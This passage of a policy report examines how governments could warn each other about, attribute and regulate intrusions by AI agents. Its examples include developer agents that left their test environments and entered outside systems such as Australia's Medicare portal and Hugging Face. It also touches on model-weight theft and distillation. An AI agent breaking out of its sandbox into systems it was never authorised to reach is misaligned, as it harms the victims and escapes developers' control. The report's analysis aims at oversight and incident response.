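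A first warning can be short. The recipient needs the affected system, the times of the activity, the internet addresses the agent used, what it read or changed, and whether it still has access. OpenAI's email covered much of this. It described the files the agent had read and a small test file it had created, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. A fuller report could follow within two weeks, with logs and a description of the agent's assigned task.

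Sharing details of the flaw with a rival is risky. A warning to Beijing that explained how an AI agent had broken into a Chinese hospital's network might also show Chinese intelligence how to break into American hospitals. The first message could instead tell the victim which machine to disconnect while the software's maker prepared a fix. The victim would lack some of the details for a while, and a suspicious government might reasonably ask what else the sender was leaving out.

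Penalties can also discourage reporting. Australia's review suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, and separately suggested legal protection for those that report promptly. The offence could delay the reports that the protection is meant to encourage, because a company facing prosecution will want its lawyers to read everything before it sends a warning. A sensible compromise would limit the use of the warning as evidence but allow investigators to build a case from other records.

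### Showing that nobody ordered the intrusion

Governments routinely deny hacking one another, so a denial is weak evidence that a government didn't order an intrusion. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is much stronger evidence, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would seldom want to draw attention to it.

Suppose a government discovers a foreign AI agent in its network and initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Suppose also that the country it came from would send an early warning in 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks. If a warning has arrived, the chance of a deliberate attack falls from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60), or about 8%. If no warning has arrived, the chance rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%.

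A government's failure to warn others is weaker evidence of a deliberate attack when developers are bad at noticing what their agents do. If developers detect and report only 20% of accidents, the absence of a warning raises the chance that an incident was deliberate only to about 54%. Better monitoring would let honest governments warn of more accidents, which would make a dishonest government's silence more suspicious.

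A spy service could exploit this by confessing to a minor intrusion to hide a serious one. The sender would therefore need to provide evidence the victim could check, starting with logs to compare with the victim's own. The agent's instructions would help show its purpose, though the sender could forge them. Stopping the agent at once and helping to remove anything it left behind would also add some credibility. None of this rules out that someone ordered the intrusion, but a false story becomes harder to maintain as more details have to match.

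### How earlier warning systems worked

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The following June, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link. It carried typed messages by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent regular test messages to find faults before a crisis. The agreement required the two governments to keep the line working, but it did not oblige either to report anything.

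The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the ship only to investigate. An AI incident could call for the same kind of message, in which one government explains alarming activity before another misreads it. The hotline helped less when one side had something to hide. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

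The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships had shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided, and their aircraft had flown mock attacks. The two governments agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, stop simulating attacks and announce dangerous exercises in advance. Their naval attachés exchanged information about collisions and other incidents, and officers met every year, mostly out of public view, to review what had happened. The arrangement lasted through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

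The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked best when neither navy wanted a collision. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. Each side knew what the other was doing, so better communication could not have settled the dispute. For AI, the agreement's regular meetings are probably the part most worth copying. Engineers from two countries could compare logs of minor incidents and learn how the other side investigates before a serious one occurs.

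Governments took on a duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents after the explosion at the Chernobyl plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactivity. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident could send a significant radioactive release across a border. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send updates. Each member also names a contact point available at all hours.

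The convention lets the state where the accident happened judge whether the release is significant. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source and no country gave notice of an accident. The convention also makes warnings about nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. Governments would probably insist on similar exceptions for the AI agents their militaries and spy services use, so a protocol might cover mistakes by companies such as OpenAI but not by agencies such as the NSA.

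Europeans knew about the ruthenium because their detectors picked it up. An AI agent may copy a file without the victim ever noticing. Notification by the developer is therefore more important than it is for a nuclear accident, and a broken promise to notify is harder to detect.

The closest precedent is an agreement that Presidents Obama and Putin reached in June 2013. Their governments' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software that appeared to come from each other's territory. Officials could send formal questions about cyber incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had operated a round-the-clock link since the 1980s. A separate secure telephone line connected the White House's cyber coordinator with a senior official at Russia's Security Council.

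Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, soon after these links were set up, and cooperation largely stopped. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the centers to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. By then Russian military intelligence had already stolen the Democratic Party's emails, and the leaks continued. The warning may have deterred some attacks on election day, though nobody outside the Russian government can be sure. The 2013 arrangement assumed that each government would want to help identify an intruder on its territory, which makes little sense when the intruder works for that government.

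### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security when he met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Chinese state media mentioned only talks on issues "relating to AI", according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept its controls on chip exports out of the proposal. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, since Beijing could accept the alerts while still objecting to the controls.

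President Trump and President Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's promise of a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", and the White House described the outcome in similar terms. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If an AI agent got into a military network, they would need to decide whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

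On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release. But the channel was not yet operating in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reports that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

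Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The public accounts overlap, but each government emphasised different things.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Channel agreed in September | For incidents involving "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term | For AI incidents |
| AI risk after Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails", with no details | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |
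| Human control | Humans must be involved in major military action | AI must always remain under human control |

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Xi's statement about human control covers AI in general, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays it from the state news agency Xinhua. The statements are compatible, but a promise about launching military operations would not have stopped an agent that was only looking for medical statistics.

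Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November but did not say what they would be or when talks would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Since then, neither government appears to have announced that the alert channel has opened. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives officials a convenient deadline.

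Neither government has publicly said what would count as an incident under a protocol, how soon it would have to be reported, or which offices would send and receive the warnings. Bessent's references to "serious" incidents and national security could exclude anything as minor as the Medicare breach. A high threshold would reserve the channel for emergencies, but officials would get little practice using it and few chances to build trust.

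Beijing has also refused calls on existing lines. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. An AI alert channel would be more dependable if technical staff could use it without waiting for their leaders' permission. But progress on it has so far come mainly through summits and meetings between economic officials, which leaves it vulnerable to disputes over trade and chips. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

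### What American allies have

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, learned of the Medicare breach from Services Australia five days after OpenAI's email. The published timeline does not show any American agency warning Australia, one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, though it is unclear whether any American agency knew of the breach.

The Five Eyes countries already exchange secret intelligence every day, through channels that Britain and Canada have agreed to use for sensitive reports on AI. But the allies' recent public commitments are mostly about things other than warning each other of AI incidents. In June the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued joint advice on AI threats, which Cyber Daily summarises as patching faster, cutting unnecessary connections and rehearsing responses to an attack. The advice may help an organisation withstand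 a rogue agent, but it does not oblige anyone to tell the organisation that an agent has got in.

In November the United States and nine partners, including Australia, Britain and Japan, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA. Canada, France and Germany did not sign. The commitment on alerts in the Paris Declaration is closer to what allies need, but it will be of limited use until governments name the people who send and receive them.

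The US government has publicly promised China a dedicated channel for AI incidents but has not announced an equivalent for its allies as a group. An ally would probably still hear about an incident sooner, because its officials already know whom to call and have less reason to suspect a trick. Secret arrangements may also exist. But the Medicare warning was slow to reach the right people despite good relations, and once US officials had built the system for China, they could offer allies the same alerts with little extra work.

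Allied governments also have reason to put the duty directly on the companies, as Australia plans to do. Such a law would still apply if Washington were slow or unwilling to pass on a warning, and most frontier developers want to keep doing business in allied countries. But if every country set its own deadline and form, a developer whose agent had entered systems in 20 countries would have to prepare 20 different reports while still investigating the incident. A common form and a shared list of contact points would avoid much of that work, and allies could agree on both without waiting for the channel with Beijing to open.

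## Agreements on cybercrime and state hacking

A government that discovers a break-in to its systems wants to find the intruder and discourage further attempts. States have tried four kinds of agreement, each relying on a different kind of pressure.

| Agreement | Whose behaviour it targets | What is meant to change that behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal-law treaties, such as the Budapest Convention | Criminals | A better chance of arrest across borders |
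| Political norms, such as the UN's eleven norms of 2015 | Governments | Criticism from other states |
| Bilateral deals, such as the US–China pledge of 2015 | One rival government | The other government's threats, including sanctions |
| Codes for a market, such as the Pall Mall Process | Buyers and sellers of hacking tools | Lost government contracts |

These agreements were drafted with human intruders in mind, not a company's AI agent that breaks into a foreign system without orders.

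### How the Budapest Convention helps police

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States and Japan but not China, India or Russia. Members must make it a crime to intentionally enter a computer system without permission, give their police the power to have data preserved, and help with one another's investigations.

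Suppose Portuguese police trace an attack on a hospital to a rented server in Ohio. The hosting company might delete its logs within days, while a formal request for evidence can take months or years. The convention therefore requires every member to run a 24-hour contact point. The Portuguese contact point asks the American one to have the logs preserved for at least 60 days, and Portugal uses that time to send the formal request. The hosting company normally hands over little until the American authorities approve the request.

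This procedure helps police catch an attacker but seldom stops an attack in progress. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved AISI's hardest range in under a day, so a similar attack on a real company could end before anyone asks for the logs.

Some evidence suggests that the convention deters crime. *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) studied denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding, in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. It used attacks with forged return addresses, which researchers can detect by monitoring unused addresses for the victims' replies. Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%, but there was no similar effect in countries that enforced it with a reservation on international cooperation.

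Other changes might explain part of the decline. Governments chose when to join, and some may also have been improving their police. Network operators were learning to filter out forged traffic. Internet use was also growing quickly, and *What drives cybercrime?* finds that the number of internet users is strongly related to the number of these attacks. The result for countries with reservations is the strongest evidence against these explanations, because better policing or filtering at home should have helped those countries too. But governments that avoid cooperation may differ from the others in ways the data do not capture.

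*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found a larger effect. It covered 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the convention cut attacks originating from a country by 16% to 25%. The later study's lower figure is safer to use because it is based on more countries and on enforcement as well as membership.

According to HKUST's summary of the later study (2017), the convention helped its members but displaced some crime to countries outside it. If members would otherwise have suffered 1,000 attacks, an 11.8% fall would have spared them 118. If half of those attacks had moved to other countries, the worldwide total would have fallen by only 59.

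The convention's membership has more than tripled since 2008, yet denial-of-service attacks have become far larger. In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, a program that hijacks cameras and routers, to make Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many users. Three Americans later pleaded guilty to creating Mirai, but they had already published the code, and others kept using it. Arrests would likewise do little to stop the use of ARTEX, an AI attack tool, because copies of it also survive.

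### The UN convention and its proposed AI crimes

Russia had long wanted a UN treaty to replace the Budapest Convention, and the General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. By early November 2026 it had 95 signatories and three ratifications, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. ABC Color's *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU* (2026) reports that Nicaragua's parliament has unanimously approved the treaty, so Nicaragua could become the fourth country to ratify it.

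The signatories include China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. The United States did not sign at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, and the State Department told The Record at the time that it was still reviewing the treaty. In the summer of 2026, the United States, Canada and Japan were not on the list of signatories.

The treaty resembles the Budapest Convention in many ways and sets up its own round-the-clock network. It could bring in countries that would never join a European treaty. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) makes that case for Indonesia, which signed in September and lost more than $500 million to online fraud and illegal gambling in 2025. Critics worry that governments will use the treaty to gather evidence against dissidents, because it covers electronic evidence of any serious crime and leaves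 much of human rights protection to national law.

Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, the three countries that have ratified the treaty, have each added reservations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. All three refuse to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the treaty. Azerbaijan will treat unauthorised access as a crime only if the intruder breached security measures in order to obtain data or had some other dishonest or criminal intent. That definition would probably not cover a company whose AI agent had accidentally gone outside its test environment.

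Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to outlaw the intentional spreading of false information with AI. A broader Russian draft covers the "criminal use of AI" and includes a catch-all clause for other harmful acts committed through computers. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want proof that existing law has a gap.

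The doubters have the better argument on AI. A criminal who uses an agent to break into a bank commits the same offence as one who types the commands himself, and the treaty's wording already covers both. The harder case is an intrusion that nobody intended, which a new offence of using AI for crime would not cover.

### The UN's eleven norms

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure that serves the public or attack its computer emergency response teams. They should help a state that is under attack and asks for assistance, and should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts. The norms do not forbid ordinary spying, which may be one reason so many governments could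 accept them.

In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence, though Russia had helped to write the norms. The norms still gave governments an agreed standard to cite when they criticised Russia, and they may have prevented other attacks. But their effect is very hard to measure, because no one knows how many attacks states would have carried out without them.

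In 2026, a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, took over this work from a series of temporary groups. It held its first plenary session from 20 to 24 July. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that Russia and several other countries wanted new rules to be legally binding, while most Western governments wanted them to be voluntary. The dispute continued in October at the UN's First Committee, where France and Ukraine attacked a Russian draft resolution, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

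States have also shut many of the people who deal with attacks out of the Global Mechanism. They blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part, and Russia alone objected to 43. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) points out that a single state's objection is enough to block an organisation, which cannot appeal. Kommersant adds that European states rejected some of the Russian applicants.

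AI has a modest place in these talks. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the previous working group's final report recognised that AI models make malicious activity easier, but the United States and Israel opposed covering AI in detail because they thought it was outside the group's mandate. The UN's directory of national contact points may be more immediately useful, because a government could send a warning about an AI agent through it without waiting for a new channel.

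### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. They did not promise to stop spying on each other's governments. Xi had reason to want a deal because American officials were preparing sanctions over commercial hacking shortly before his visit to Washington.

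The main evidence of an effect is *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security firm FireEye. FireEye examined 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. Of the break-ins, 182 were on networks in the United States. The number of active break-ins fell by about 90% in two years.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with stealing commercial secrets in May 2014, so American pressure may already have been working. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which would have discouraged officers from hacking for private profit.

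FireEye's count included only the intrusions it detected, mostly at its customers and in its own investigations, so a group that learned to hide would have dropped out of the figures. The count also combined spying on governments with commercial theft, so it is an imperfect test of a pledge that covered only the theft. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies after September 2015.

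In November 2018 a senior NSA official said publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the deal. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems, allegedly in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Britain, Australia and several other allies backed the accusation. By then the trade war had also worsened relations between the United States and China.

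The evidence suggests that the pledge confirmed a change already under way and may have prolonged it for a year or two. It was most useful while Beijing believed that violations would lead to sanctions. To get a similar deal on AI agents, an American president would need an equally credible threat, and probably a better way to count violations than one company's customer records.

### A code for the market in hacking tools

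Some companies sell governments tools to break into phones and computers. The best known is the Israeli firm NSO Group. Researchers have found its Pegasus spyware on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to restrain this market, and in April 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed its voluntary code of practice. They promised to regulate and supervise their own agencies' use of such tools and to consider a seller's record before buying.

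Governments are the main lawful customers for expensive spyware, so a seller that loses several of them loses much of its income. The code has less influence on companies with many customers outside the group. There does not seem to be a study of the code's effect comparable to the one on the Budapest Convention, and it would be difficult to separate that effect from the effect of American sanctions and trade restrictions on spyware firms.

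AI makes this approach less effective against cheap attacks. The developer of ARTEX released it for anyone to use, so governments have no contract to cancel. But OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their strongest cyber models and vet the customers, much as a spyware company might. A government that bought access to such a model for hacking could apply the Pall Mall code's conditions, including supervising its own agency and recording every target.

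### NotPetya and the allied response

On 27 June 2017 attackers sent a destructive program to Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular accounting package. The program, later named NotPetya, spread beyond Ukraine and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It cost businesses worldwide more than $10 billion, according to Ngày Nay's *Liên hợp quốc*.

In February 2018 Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, Denmark and others publicly blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack. A joint accusation is more persuasive than one from a single government if each government has checked the evidence against its own intelligence. The accused state also finds it harder to retaliate against only one accuser. But joint accusations are slow, because agencies must decide how much they can reveal without exposing their sources.

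The United States imposed sanctions over NotPetya a month after the attribution, freezing the US assets of Russian intelligence agencies and officers. The EU needed the agreement of every member and did not impose its own sanctions until July 2020, three years after the attack. Intelligence officers rarely keep money in the US or EU, so the sanctions probably did them little direct financial harm.

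Russia has not released another program that spread as widely or did as much damage as NotPetya. Sanctions may have contributed, but NotPetya also hit Russian companies, which gave Moscow a reason to be more careful. Russian attacks continued. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems that used the Viasat satellite network, including many elsewhere in Europe. Western governments blamed Russia within eleven weeks, compared with almost eight months for NotPetya.

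AI tools will make it harder to keep up that speed. Investigators often recognise a group by its software and habits, but many unrelated attackers can run the same AI framework. The European Commission still has not named a culprit for October's intrusion.

NATO has deliberately not specified when a cyberattack would trigger a response from the whole alliance. Under Article 5 of its treaty, members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, though each decides what help to give. NATO leaders said in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead to a decision under Article 5, and added in 2021 that a series of smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, recently repeated that a large-scale cyberattack could be grounds for invoking Article 5 in certain circumstances, UNN reports.

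The vague threshold for invoking NATO's Article 5 makes it risky for an attacker to aim just below it, but also leaves a victim unsure of support. Albania considered invoking the article after an Iranian attack on government services in 2022 but decided against it. An intrusion by a company's AI agent would almost certainly not qualify once the victim knew it was an accident.

### When a state answers for an AI agent

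International law does not normally hold a state responsible for what private companies do. A state is responsible for its own agencies, and for private actors that it instructs, directs or controls. The usual reference for these rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The table applies the rules to three AI cases.

| Who ran the agent | Is the state responsible for the intrusion? |
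|---|---|
| A company testing its own model | Normally no |
| A company carrying out a government's instructions | Probably yes |
| A government institute such as AISI | Probably yes, even if the agent exceeded its task |

The American government was therefore probably not responsible for the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, unless it had directed the work. Funding the company would not be enough. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for all their abuses, because it had not been shown to control the operations in which they occurred. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva warns in *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility* that states may escape responsibility in the same way for AI operations they finance or benefit from.

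State and corporate cyber operations may become harder to tell apart. The United States has a new programme for cyber operations by private firms, and Just Security finds nothing in the memo behind it that excludes AI agents. If a firm's agent attacked systems in the wrong country during such an operation, the US government could not easily describe the incident as a private matter.

A state is responsible for its officials' actions even when they disobey orders, and the same reasoning could apply to an AI agent run by a government institute such as AISI. But the rule was written with people in mind, and no international court has applied it to software. Governments also disagree about whether breaking into a foreign computer is in itself unlawful. France holds that an unauthorised intrusion by a state into French systems may breach its sovereignty, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty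 creates a separate rule against such intrusions. If an AISI agent broke into a French ministry's systems without doing damage, France could claim a violation and Britain would dispute it.

Lawyers disagree about how much AI changes international law. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent, so automated actions challenge their foundations. That goes too far for state responsibility, because the 2001 articles on the subject contain no general requirement of intent. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) finds that international law relies increasingly on effects, causation and foreseeability, which a court can assess without establishing intent.

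The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a workshop where some experts thought that AI changed cyber operations only in degree and that existing law was generally sufficient. Others expected attacks to reach a scale that states could not handle. The experts were mainly discussing war, where a commander has at least chosen to use the AI system.

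### What due diligence asks of the company's home state

A state may have a duty to act against an intrusion even if it is not responsible for the intrusion. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another country's rights. Lawyers call the care this requires due diligence.

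Governments disagree about whether the duty of due diligence is binding online. *Due diligence*, published by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan and eight other countries among those that call it an obligation. Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm. The United States, home to most of the companies concerned, said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation.

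Israel argues, in a statement recorded in the Cyber Policy Portal, that due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where a state can usually supervise the polluting power plant. Most of cyberspace is private and decentralised, so Israel prefers voluntary cooperation. The argument fits a criminal on a rented server reasonably well. It fits frontier AI less well, because a handful of large companies run the strongest models and a government could inspect them much as it inspects power plants.

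By contrast, CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that the duty is already binding but that states have never applied it. Its main example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020 while local authorities ignored them. The article also claims that UN experts confirmed the duty in 2021, but their report presented it as one of the voluntary norms.

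Governments that accept the duty mostly agree that it requires reasonable effort, not a guaranteed result, but they differ on the details. Denmark and the Czech Republic say the duty applies only to significant or serious harm, a threshold the Medicare breach would probably not meet. Austria thinks a state must at least inform the victim, but does not expect it to monitor every network constantly. The African Union would take account of a state's resources, which would help a poor country more than the United States.

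The duty also depends on knowledge, and Washington may not have known of the Medicare breach before Australia did. A rule that applied only to known intrusions would give governments a reason not to ask their companies about them. The African Union, Austria and the Czech Republic avoid this problem by also covering intrusions a state should have known about. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, so each publicised incident strengthens the case against a government that does nothing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, American officials could hardly call a similar incident unforeseeable.

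Luo (2026) proposes that a state wanting to meet the duty regulate the companies that supply computing power, since they can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. That would help most against criminals who rent servers, and less when a developer is testing its own model, because the cloud company may see only a good customer using a lot of computing power. In those cases, a government would do better to require containment, live monitoring and prompt warnings from the developer.

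The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. In June, UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) announced a meeting between the commission's members and cyber diplomats. The commission often spends many years on a subject, and governments can ignore its conclusions.

### Criminal intent when nobody gave the order

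Criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew and intended. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the offence of unauthorised access requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Another section covers reckless damage, and counts "causing an act to be done" as doing it. In *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer doubts that this is enough, reasoning that the recklessness concerns the harm from an act that the person knew to be unauthorised. An engineer who did not know that an AI agent would attack an outside computer would therefore seem to fall outside the offence.

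American lawyers have argued both sides. For the more severe reading, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) draws on the case of Robert Morris, a student who released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled thousands of computers. Morris said he had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intend the unauthorised access. The comparison helps prosecutors only up to a point, because Morris built his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to attack targets inside a closed test.

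No American court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program carries out an intrusion on its own, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). An appeals court ruled on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's shopping agents had illegally entered customer accounts, but those agents were acting for human users. A lawsuit by Hugging Face might have provided a clearer test, but the company's chief executive said it would not take legal action.

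In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law for now treats an AI agent very differently. A victim can still sue for negligence, but must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. HSF Kramer also expects civil claims to be easier than prosecutions. But a civil claim suits a company with measurable losses better than a government whose portal an agent entered without doing much damage.

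The doubt about intent could also weaken police cooperation. Many countries help with a foreign investigation only if the act would be a crime under their own law. This may not matter in the first days, because the police do not yet know who or what broke in and can ask for logs as usual. Once the developer explains that its agent acted without orders, the developer's home country could decide no crime occurred and stop helping.

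Australia's suggested offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model would avoid the problem, because a court would examine how the company had contained and monitored its agent without having to find that anyone wanted the intrusion. But if Australia alone had such an offence, it could still struggle to get evidence from California. If allies adopted similar wording, the same conduct could be a crime in both countries, and they could then investigate it through the Budapest Convention's contact points and procedures.

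## Keeping model weights and chips from adversaries

Laws against hacking govern how people use a tool, but governments also try to keep the strongest tools from their rivals. A rival can get the abilities of a model like GPT-6 Astra by stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers to copy it, or by waiting for someone to release an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

### Theft, copying and open release

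A thief who takes a model's weights has the whole model at once. The developer can make theft harder by keeping few copies of the weights and monitoring the data that leaves its servers.

Distillation, which means copying a model through its answers, requires no break-in. The copier opens accounts, sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The copy is usually weaker than the original but much cheaper to make. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also produce, so the model's developer has to look for patterns across many accounts. The developer can also check customers' identities and hide the reasoning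 that the model writes before it answers. Restricting access probably helps most, because a copier can't easily hide among two hundred vetted customers.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A government can press developers at home to test a model before publishing it, but it has little influence over those abroad. It can try to slow foreign developers by limiting their access to training chips.

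### How well developers guard their weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attack that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attack the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
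| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading spy service | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

One way to protect model weights from theft is to limit outgoing traffic. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. If its servers can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy the file, which gives the security team time to notice. At 100 megabytes a second, the theft would take less than three hours. Customers mostly receive text, which takes little space, so the limit need not slow the service much.

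Developers seldom say which level they meet, but some have published their aims. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, but its target did not cover its most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so it falls somewhat short of level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 recommended roughly level 2 for models that give attackers substantial help. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for protection against insiders, non-state attackers and any other attackers the developer expects.

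RAND thought that nobody could reach level 5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited this judgement when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino from that May, concluded that most frontier companies were still vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. It offered no company-by-company evidence, but the developers' own targets support its conclusion. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to help developers and data centres detect threats, and the government to run a small pilot to find out what much stronger protection would cost.

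The RAND scale may also now underestimate what attackers can do at each budget, because RAND set the budgets before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. A level 2 attacker's $10,000 would now pay for about 60 typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, though nobody was defending that network.

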